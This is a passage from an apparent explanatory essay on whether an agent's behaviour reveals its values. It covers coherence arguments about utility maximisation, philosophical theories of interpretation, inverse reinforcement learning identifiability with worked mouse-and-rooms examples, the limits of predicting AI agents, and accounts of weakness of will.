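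Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't settle whether Maurice is rational either, even though in it the desirability of a proposition doesn't depend on how finely we divide it. Suppose that staying at home is worth 10 to Maurice without the shame and 0 with it, that Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4, and that he thinks shame is as likely as not. Then staying at home, with the shame left unspecified, is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That puts it between Rome and mountaineering, so this ranking isn't circular. But when Maurice chooses, he knows whether the alternative to home is Rome or mountaineering, so he compares 10 with 6 or 0 with 4 and makes the same choices as before.

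Mamou's defence may save the Humean, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out what Maurice values. She could tell whether his choices satisfy the axioms only if she already knew what he cares about, which is what she is trying to learn.

The problem also affects premise 5, that humans violate the axioms. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options were worded in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. Theorists usually call this inconsistent because the numbers are the same under both wordings. As Mamou points out, that assumes that people care only about the numbers, and that "saved" and "not dead" mean the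 same to them. If we let ideal agents split outcomes as they like, we have to let humans do the same, and then humans satisfy the axioms too. The contrast between ideal agents and humans therefore depends on a rule about which differences matter, and the axioms don't include one.

### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about whole patterns of behaviour in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was responding to the argument that an agent that violates the axioms misses chances to do better by its own standards, so a very capable AI would presumably correct any violation that humans could spot, and should therefore look to us like an agent that maximises expected utility. Many people think such an agent would be dangerous. Shah replied that anything can look like an expected utility maximiser, so looking like one tells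 us very little.

To see why, let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be the agent's next action. For any policy, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it gets 0 at that step. So the policy maximises U, no matter what the policy is. (If departing from the policy could prolong the agent's life and so earn it more later, we can set U to 0 at every step after the first departure.)

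Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. The utility function U gives it 1 for each twitch, so it maximises U perfectly. Nobody can exploit it with a money pump, and it is hard to see what exploiting it would mean, because it doesn't seem to have preferences in the ordinary sense. The same goes for an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". Shah adds that the robot could in principle be intelligent, because it might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on the motors.

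The twitching robot is a counterexample to premise 3. Its choices satisfy the axioms and it never makes an error in maximising U, so it is an ideal agent on the definition used so far. But U is just a description of what the robot does, not something it values. A robot that really wanted to twitch as much as possible would plug itself in when its battery ran low, whereas this one would keep twitching until the battery died.

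For the same reason, U is useless for prediction. Suppose the robot twitches left or right once a second. Ten twitches can form 1,024 different sequences, and for each sequence, some utility function rewards exactly that one. After nine twitches, two of these functions still fit, one that rewards twitching left next and one that rewards twitching right.

Shah's argument concerns utility functions that a theorist constructs afterwards to fit an agent's behaviour. If an agent instead explicitly represented its utility function and maximised it, Shah would expect the agent to behave as if it had goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for an agent to represent it explicitly.

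### Limiting what counts as an outcome

A natural reply is that utility functions were never supposed to range over whole histories. If they range over a limited set of outcomes, the axioms do rule out some behaviour. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using the example of a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco.

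Suppose the traveller cares only about money and where she is, and could have stayed put each time. Let f, j and b be what it is worth to her, in dollars, to be in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. Her three trips imply that

j − 50 > f,  b − 50 > j,  f − 50 > b.

Adding these together gives f + j + b − 150 > f + j + b, which is impossible, so no utility function over cities and money can explain what she did. But if outcomes are whole histories, we can explain it by saying that she likes going round in a circle.

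Ngo points out that no theorem requires us to define outcomes as cities rather than histories. He considers the proposal that an outcome should be a snapshot of the world at one moment, and finds that it excludes sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot would show whether she had succeeded, because records of earlier readers could be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. People who think it matters morally how they bring about a result also care about more than snapshots.

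A person's utility function might also change over time, and the axioms don't forbid that. Ngo thinks this is less of a problem for very capable AI systems, which would have reason to preserve their goals.

Snapshots don't reliably rule out the circular journey either. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, she is in a new state, and she might value it more than the one she left. We can call her inconsistent only if we ignore these changes because they seem unimportant to us. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

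So the reply works only once somebody has chosen the outcomes. One way to choose them is to look at how the agent came to exist. If evolution or training rewards agents for where they end up, agents that spend resources travelling in circles will tend to lose out to agents that don't. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour but suggests that there may still be pressure towards having goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, defends the same view. This seems plausible for agents that face such a process, but an observer who relies on it is using evidence about the agent's origins that isn't in its preferences.

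### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett on choosing an interpretation

Philosophers of mind had already looked for ways to choose between interpretations that fit the same behaviour. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who doesn't understand a speaker's language. The interpreter can't know in detail what the speaker believes before understanding what she says, so he has to work out her beliefs and her meanings together. Suppose she utters an unfamiliar word whenever it rains. The word could mean "rain", or it could mean "sunshine" if she is always wrong about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should choose meanings that make true as many as possible of the sentences she accepts, so he should translate the word as "rain".

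Davidson wanted to find out which sentences a speaker accepts by starting with her preferences. An interpreter who did not yet know what the sentences meant would observe which of two she would rather have true, then use Jeffrey's decision theory to separate what she believes from what she wants.

It is hard to say whether Davidson treats values as facts. He thought that principles such as charity are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who follows them isn't just making things up. But he also accepted that several interpretations could be equally good, and that there would be no fact about which was right. He compared their differences to that between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* notes that his critics doubt the differences are so harmless.

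Lewis does treat values as facts. He thought that our everyday understanding of people works like a scientific theory that defines "belief" and "desire" by what causes these states and what they cause. Someone's desire for tea is whichever inner state has the right causes and effects, such as leading her to put the kettle on if she believes there is tea in the cupboard. On this view, if nothing inside the twitching robot combines with its predictions to produce its movements, it has no desires, however well U fits its movements.

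Lewis's constraints on interpretation include a principle of charity, which asks what Karl ought to believe given his evidence, rather than which interpretation would make the most of his beliefs true. Karl can therefore be wrong if his evidence was misleading. The principle also covers desires, so Karl should want roughly what it would make sense for somebody with his history to want. A second principle, rationalisation, says that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Rationalisation alone would allow almost any goal, since a strange enough desire makes sense of any action. Charity about desires limits which goals the interpreter can assign, as Broome's rules do for Maurice. It lets the interpreter count "home" as two different outcomes depending on whether Maurice would look like a coward, but not depending on whether the number of pigeons in Rome was odd or even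 that day.

Daniel Dennett's approach is closer to treating values as useful attributions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong 2019) quotes his instructions for taking what he called the intentional stance. You decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The stance is worth taking when it predicts well. It works well for predicting that the program AlphaZero will win a game of Go, but badly for predicting the path of a planet, where physics does better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson read Dennett as holding that we project beliefs and desires onto what is really just a physical system. Dennett resisted such a sharp contrast. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he argued that the patterns we describe as beliefs and desires are really there, because they let us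 describe and predict behaviour using far less information than a list of physical details would require.

Armstrong goes further than Dennett and writes that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world". People instinctively interpret one another in similar ways, so their interpretations feel like discoveries. We already have the machinery for understanding angry people, so we find it easy to explain a storm by saying that Thor is angry. Electromagnetism would be a far simpler explanation for something without that machinery.

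Armstrong also separates two reasons for attributing preferences to people. Dennett wanted to predict what people would do, whereas Armstrong wants to know what they prefer so that an AI system could satisfy those preferences. An account that is good for prediction might be bad for this second purpose, and Armstrong supports the point with his and Mindermann's result about simplicity (explained in "Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors"). He imagines an AI system that can predict and manipulate humans perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational, and he thinks this conclusion wouldn't be a mistake.

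These views have different implications for premise 3. For Lewis, a utility function that fits an agent's preferences, even perfectly consistent ones, captures what the agent values only if it also satisfies charity and corresponds to something inside the agent. For Dennett, it would be enough for the function to be part of the best way to predict the agent, but then if two functions predicted equally well, neither would be a better account of what the agent values.

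### Whether decision theory solves Lewis's problem

Lewis's interpreter has to work out Karla's beliefs and desires from physical facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that decision theory offers the best hope of doing this. The interpreter can't start with the principle of charity, because applying it requires knowing what evidence Karla has and how likely she thought things were before she had it. Her preferences seem easier to find, since they might show in her physical behaviour. If they satisfy the right axioms, the interpreter could then use a representation theorem to derive her beliefs and desires.

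They argue that none of the existing theorems is adequate. Jeffrey's theorem leaves open which of two things Karla thinks more likely, as it did with Ana and the weather, even though there could easily be a fact about which she thinks more likely.

Savage's theorem relies on preferences about impossible acts, which no choice could reveal. Even in a version that weakens his assumptions, Karla must rank an act that has the same consequence whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. The interpreter also has to decide what the states, acts and outcomes are, and Karla may not divide up the world in the same way. Maurice raised this problem, and here it arises before the interpreter has attributed any desires to her.

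The remedies for Jeffrey's theory don't help the interpreter either. Bradley's remedy needs preferences between conditionals, such as the preference Karla might have for "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" over "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can let her choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but that is a different choice, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson can't see how he could offer her a choice between the conditionals themselves. Joyce's remedy starts from Karla's judgments about what is more likely, which are part of what the interpreter was trying to discover.

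They don't claim to have shown that no decision theory could work, though they call the prospect "bleak". Their argument assumes that there is a fact about what Karla believes and wants. Someone who rejected that assumption could say that the theorems leave nothing out, because there is nothing more to know about her.

Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, agrees that an agent's choices leave her beliefs and desires largely undetermined, but credits the point to Lewis himself. According to Elliott, Lewis had already argued convincingly that even a person's choices and sensory evidence together do not determine what she believes and wants. If so, the failure of the theorems damages Lewis's view less than it seems to, and his view relies more on constraints such as charity.

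### Measuring whether a goal predicts behaviour

Even if any behaviour maximises some utility function, we can still ask when it is worth describing something as a maximiser. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But it argues that if modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. Some researchers have tried to make this precise by attributing a goal to something only if the goal predicts its behaviour better than a rival account does.

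In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed such a comparison in *Agents and Devices*, a paper inspired by Dennett. They describe a "device" directly by the outputs it produces for given inputs, and an "agent" by what it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other, based only on its behaviour.

Suppose a cleaning robot passes ten junctions, each with a left and a right exit, and its charger is behind one exit or the other at random. It takes the exit towards the charger nine times out of ten. One account says that the robot is trying to reach the charger and succeeds 90% of the time at each junction. A rival account says that it pays no attention to the charger and is equally likely to go either way. The probabilities they give to what happened are

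0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098.

The first probability is about 40 times the second. Someone who initially thought the two accounts equally likely should now be about 98% confident that the robot is trying to reach the charger. But that confidence depends on which rival accounts she considered. The hypothesis that the robot follows the rule "turn towards the charger" would predict its movements just as well as the goal does, so her choice between those two would depend on how plausible she found each to begin with.

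Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in 2024, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, that compares a goal with random guessing. The observer takes a utility function and predicts that the agent will choose better options more often, with a number β for how reliably it does so. When β is 0, the prediction is a pure guess. The observer uses whichever β gives the best predictions and measures how much better they are than guessing. If the charger is worth 1 to the robot and the other exit 0, the best β predicts that it will choose correctly 90% of the time, and the score per junction is

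0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A robot that always went towards the charger would score 1 bit, the maximum when there are two options. One that did so half the time would score 0.

The measure doesn't rule out Shah's utility functions unless we limit the candidates. Suppose another robot turns left at every junction. It scores 0 for the goal of reaching the charger, but the full 1 bit for a utility function that rewards turning left. Any agent that never acts at random would likewise get the maximum score for a utility function U that rewards doing what its policy does. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer specify a set of utility functions, or the features of the world that the utility should depend on. An observer who allows only functions of where the robot ends up can exclude the reward for turning left. The same robot is less of a problem for a comparison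 like Orseau's, because "always turn left" is also a short description of a device, so the goal adds nothing.

The observer must also decide which system to measure. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group of agents counts as a single agent. One of their examples is a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, in which a critic predicts how much reward an action will bring and an actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part maximises the reward itself, because the critic's goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating, but we can accurately describe the two together as one agent that does.

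In this framework, something is an agent with respect to a utility function if it responds to every situation with a strategy that maximises the function's expected value. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that everything is then an agent with respect to a constant utility function. If every outcome is worth 5, every strategy is equally good, so nothing a system does could count as a mistake. Describing a system this way rules out no behaviour, so it can't lead to a false prediction. With a constant function, every β gives the same guess, so the function scores 0 on MacDermott's measure.

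To exclude the emptiest cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy changes in at least one case when the workings of its surroundings change. Ana would pass, because she would rethink her commute if the buses became twice as fast. The twitching robot would fail, because it would twitch the same way whatever the effects. But the condition doesn't restrict the utility function, so a system whose strategy changed haphazardly whenever its surroundings did would also pass, even with a constant utility function.

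## What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward function

Premise 4, that an observer can recover what an agent values, should be easiest to defend for an agent that never makes mistakes. Suppose an observer knows that an agent is optimal, meaning it always takes an action that maximizes total reward. The observer also knows the agent's whole policy, how its environment works and how heavily it discounts later rewards, but not its reward function.

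The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked on this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two uses in mind. One was to study animals and people, who may learn by trial and error to collect reward, much as some machines do. The other was to teach a machine a task by giving it the rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. The machine could instead copy the expert's policy, but a reward function is often a much shorter description of the behaviour.

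### The condition for an optimal policy

Suppose a mouse is in a row of three rooms. At each step it must move to a neighbouring room, except that it can stay in the left or right room. It always moves right until it reaches the right room, then stays there. Its discount rate γ is 0.9 per step. Each step that ends in the left, middle or right room gives it a reward of x, y or z respectively.

Ng and Russell's condition is that a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

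(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a gives them for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state, which is its own reward plus the rewards of the states that follow, discounted by γ. The condition therefore means that the policy's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

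The right room has a long-run value of 10z, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The middle room is worth y + 9z, and the left room x + 0.9y + 8.1z. The mouse stays in the right room when it could go back to the middle, so 10z ≥ y + 9z, or

z ≥ y.

It leaves the left room when it could stay, so y + 9z ≥ x + 0.9y + 8.1z, or

x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z.

The observer learns only these two inequalities, since together they imply that the mouse should also go right from the middle. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 fit, so perhaps there is cheese in the right room and nothing elsewhere. But 0, 0.9 and 1 also fit, as do 0.8, 0 and 1, which describe a mouse that leaves a room it likes for one it likes slightly more.

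Rewards of 5, 5 and 5 also fit, just as a constant utility function fits any behaviour. They give every state the same long-run value, so all the differences in the condition are zero, whatever the policy and the environment.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule assigns the mouse rewards of 0, 0 and 1. This guess is sensible, but it would be wrong about a mouse whose rewards are 0.8, 0 and 1, and watching the mouse in these rooms for longer would never correct it.

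### Potential shaping

There is even more ambiguity if the reward can depend on the move as well as the room. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policy stays the same in every environment. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve it without more knowledge of the environment.

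Suppose the mouse's rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and let Φ be 10 for the middle room and 0 for the others. The table gives the total for each move if the mouse then acts as well as possible.

| Move | Original reward | Original total | New reward | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Left room, go right | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle room, go left | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |
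| Middle room, go right | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
| Right room, go left | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right room, stay | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

In each room the same move still has the higher total, even though the new rewards look like those of a mouse that loves entering the middle room and hates leaving it for the cheese. Entering the middle room adds 9, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel out. In general, shaping lowers the total of every plan that starts in state s by Φ(s), so it can't change which plan is best.

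The difference between the two reward functions doesn't matter for predicting what the mouse will do, but it does matter for deciding where to put the mouse so that it does best. Under the original rewards, the mouse does better starting in the middle room (10) than in the left room (9), but under the new ones it does far worse there (0 against 9). Letting the mouse choose its starting room wouldn't show which rewards it has, because the choice would be one more move with its own shaped reward, and the mouse would choose the middle room either way.

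Skalse and colleagues connect this to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If an agent chooses between lotteries over whole histories by their expected total reward, then by the theorem its choices fix those totals up to a zero point and a unit. The choices don't fix the reward for each step, because changing the step rewards with a potential that is the same in every starting state shifts all the totals equally. So even if premise 2 is true of an agent's utilities for whole histories, an observer may be unable to tell which moments in a history the agent values.

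### Watching the agent in other environments

The observer could learn more by changing the mouse's surroundings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes the ambiguity that such experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't.

Representational unidentifiability is the ambiguity about a reward function that remains in every environment. Part of it comes from the arbitrary zero point and unit, which utility functions also have. Amin and Singh regard this part as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. They also include the constant reward, which makes every outcome equally good. An agent that doesn't care what happens might do anything, including act as though it wanted cheese, so no experiment can rule out indifference.

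Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. If we set the mouse's lowest reward to 0 and its highest to 1, the right room must be worth 1. Either the left room is worth 0 and the middle room anything up to 1, or the middle room is worth 0 and the left room anything up to 0.9. The observer could distinguish between these possibilities by watching the mouse in different rooms.

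Amin and Singh give the example of an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might also value a square y, but less than x, and pass through y whenever it is on the way. By moving the walls, an observer finds that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent's discount rate is 0.9 and the other squares are worth nothing, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

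An experimenter who can build any environment can find every reward to any desired accuracy. She first pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Repeating this with the chosen states identifies the best state, and a similar process with the rejected states identifies the worst. For each remaining state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble between the best and worst states, like the tickets in Ana's holiday example.

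In the left room, the mouse with rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1 would refuse a 50% or 75% chance of the right room but accept an 87.5% chance. The left room is therefore worth between 0.75 and 0.875, and each further offer halves the range. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of a thousandth, about 24 experiments are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 10 for the gambles.

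Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls on a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. On average, even the best analysis of a single maze misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. They got better estimates by choosing a series of mazes, each time picking the one that would eliminate the most reward functions in the worst case.

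### An agent that makes random mistakes

The gambles were necessary because an optimal agent's ordinary choices show only which option is better. An agent that sometimes errs can reveal how much better it is. In the standard model of such an agent, it is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

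where Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after choosing a, the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliable the agent is, as in MacDermott's measure of goal-directedness. As β grows, the agent approaches a perfect optimiser. Costly errors are always rarer than cheap ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer cycling to the bus. If they were perfect optimisers, both would cycle every day, and an observer couldn't tell whose preference was stronger. Now suppose that both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and that Ana cycles on 75% of days and Ben on 99%. With two options, the formula gives

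Q(cycle) − Q(bus) = (1/β) · ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of cycling. The difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, for Ana and ln 99, or about 4.6, for Ben. Systematic biases can be informative in a similar way, as "Inferring preferences with explicit models of human error" explains.

The observer has to know β to get these numbers. If Ben's β were 4.2 instead of 1, he would make just as few mistakes as he does now with a preference no stronger than Ana's. An observer who doesn't know a person's β can still compare the strengths of that person's preferences, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

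Skalse and colleagues stress that the method also relies on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If Ana took the bus one day in four because, like the donor who cared about both health and education, she was torn between two utility functions, the formula would still produce 1.1, but that number would no longer measure what it should.

An observer also has to know which quantity the person is noisily comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. People who compared the total reward within each clip would tend to prefer the first, which contains no collision, while people who compared how well the car was being driven would tend to prefer the second.

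Most methods for training AI systems on human comparisons assumed that people compare short stretches of behaviour by their total reward. In a simple driving-style task on a grid, Knox and colleagues predicted people's preferences better by assuming that they judge how far each stretch falls short of optimal behaviour. They also proved that unlimited comparisons of this second kind always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, whereas comparisons by total reward can fail to do so, for instance when people make no errors.

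### Exactly how much remains unknown

Skalse and colleagues work out precisely what an optimal policy leaves open. A new reward function R₂ preserves the optimal actions if and only if there is a function Ψ, which assigns a value to each state, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. So the observer can give each state any value, and can then make each inferior action fall short by any positive amount. In the mouse's three rooms there are six moves and therefore six unknown rewards. The observer can choose three room values and three shortfalls, and the only restriction is that the shortfalls are positive. For example, all the mouse's usual moves could bring 0 and all the others −1, or −1,000.

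This result rests on the assumption that an agent with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them, so an action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, a constant reward would also fit the agent's behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, carried out a similar analysis for a noisy agent. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its behaviour, and λ measures the size of the bonus. Such an agent's choices also follow an exponential formula. If it takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then its reward must have the form

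f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The function v gives the value of each state, and the observer can choose it freely. Every choice of v yields exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour.

Cao and colleagues check this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. For the noisy mouse, there are 6 rewards and the observer learns 3 numbers, which leaves 3 unknown. The observer can infer from the frequency of each mistake how far that action falls short of the best one, but can't infer v, the value of each room. Changing v alters the rewards in the same way as adding a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)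 extends the result to environments with infinitely many states.

A choice reflects both the immediate reward and the prospects it opens up, but the observer sees only their combined effect. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods avoid this problem by tacitly assuming that the agent is short-sighted. Under that assumption, v is constant and the observer can infer the rewards directly from the choice frequencies. Economists who study sequences of choices face the same difficulty, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes conventions from both fields for picking one reward function from the set. These conventions make the answer unique but give the observer no new evidence about the agent.

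A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount rate can provide better evidence. Consider an optimal mouse with γ = 0.5 and the new rewards from the table. Entering the middle room brings it 9, and the 10 it will lose on leaving is discounted to 5. It would therefore shuttle between the right and middle rooms, for a total of 6, rather than stay with the cheese for a total of 2. With the original rewards, it would stay with the cheese. For noisy agents, Cao and colleagues prove that two discount rates, or two environments that differ enough, normally identify the reward function up to a constant.

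Changing the environment can identify the reward function only if the reward depends on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. Otherwise, potential shaping can change the rewards without changing the best policy in any environment, so a mouse with the new rewards would behave the same way in all of Amin and Singh's experiments as one with the original rewards. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

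An observer can also mispredict behaviour when rewards depend on where an action leads. Suppose pressing a lever gives a mouse food half the time. A reward of 1 for food and 0 for none averages 0.5, but so does a reward of −2 for food and 3 for none, so both reward functions fit the mouse's behaviour. If the lever now gives food 90% of the time, the first average rises to 0.9 and the second falls to −1.5, so an observer who had settled on the second function would expect the mouse to start avoiding the lever. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward.

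### Predicting an optimal agent in a new setting

Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do. The maze experiments assumed that the agent understood each new maze. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop that assumption. Their observer knows that an AI system maximises expected utility and can see how much utility each of its decisions produces. The system also has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it. But the observer doesn't know the system's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what, which determine what it expects in other settings.

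In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed population, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. The AI will treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Of the observed patients, 40% already had that blood pressure, and for them A always worked and B worked half the time. From these figures, one might expect the AI to choose A.

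But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. The patients who already had that level contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's overall advantage. The AI might believe that with the drug, A would work for all the others and B for none, or the reverse. So the overall advantage it expects A to have could be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the data. In one, A works for 80% of patients on the second drug and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI would choose A if it had the first model and B if it had the second.

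The observer can predict the AI's decisions better when the new setting resembles those the AI has already met. If 90% of the observed patients already had that blood pressure, with the same results for each treatment, A's advantage would be between 0.35 and 0.55, so the AI would certainly choose A. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. They derive an exact test for weak predictability when an outside intervention fixes some feature of the environment. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns that something has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

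Knowing that the AI is rational lets the observer rule out decisions with lower expected utility, but it doesn't help with every question about the AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that an observer could never tell from any record of the AI's behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are even close to fair.

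The predictions become even weaker if the observer can measure only something related to the AI's real goal. Suppose the medical AI has its own standard of health, and a patient with a good measured result has at least a 90% chance of meeting it. A's advantage by that standard could then be anything from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the measured result relates to the AI's standard, A's advantage could be anything from −1 to 1, the widest possible range.

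## Weakness of will and the search for a person's true preferences

Premise 5 holds that humans violate the consistency axioms, so an observer cannot use them to find out what humans value. Weakness of will, which people who make the popular claim usually mention too, does not require inconsistency. Suppose a man eats a doughnut at every opportunity and thinks each time that he shouldn't. An observer could account for all his choices by assigning a utility of 1 to doughnuts and 0 to carrots. His choices conflict with something else in his mind, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

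### Acting against a judgement and breaking a resolution

For Donald Davidson, a weak-willed person acts against his own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that Davidson counted an action as weak-willed if the person does it intentionally, believes he could do something else, and judges that, all things considered, the other thing would be better. Philosophers call this judgement his "better judgement" in the sense that it is about what is better, even if it is a bad judgement.

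Richard Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution under pressure from the desires it was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires he expects to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Holton imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to. This man acts against his judgement, but Holton would call him weak-willed only if he kept vowing to give up meat and kept succumbing. Revising a resolution can also be reasonable, as when somebody who has resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, drinks because the thirst has become terrible.

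Acting against one's judgment about what is best and acting against one's plans usually occur together. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) describe a man called Newman, whose doctor has told him to lose weight or risk a fatal heart attack. Newman thinks it best to diet and plans to do so. Two weeks later a colleague brings doughnuts to work, and he eats his favourites and feels guilty. May and Holton surveyed people about this story and others in which only one of the conflicts occurs. They concluded that the ordinary concept of weakness of will is a loose cluster of features. Neither conflict is enough on its own, and people also take into account whether the action is immoral.

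Now suppose an observer sees only that Newman eats the first doughnut. At least six descriptions could be true of him.

| Description | What would make it true of Newman |
|---|---|
| Weakness of will (Davidson) | He could refuse the doughnut and thinks that refusing would be better. |
| Weakness of will (Holton) | He resolved to resist cravings like this one and abandons the resolution without good reason. |
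| Change of mind | He has reconsidered and now thinks that enjoying his food matters more than living longer. |
| Compulsion | He cannot stop himself. |
| Ignorance | He thinks the bakery has made a doughnut that suits his diet. |
| Random error | He is staring at his screen and picks up the doughnut instead of his carrot. |

If Newman has changed his mind, his eating the doughnut is good evidence of what he now values. If he picked it up by accident or was wrong about the ingredients, he may value his health as much as ever. Some of these possibilities are easy to test. A colleague could tell him what is in the doughnut, or point out that he is holding one. She could also offer him $100 to put it down. If he did, he wasn't under a compulsion to eat it. It is harder to tell weakness from a change of mind, because the difference lies in what he thinks while he is eating.

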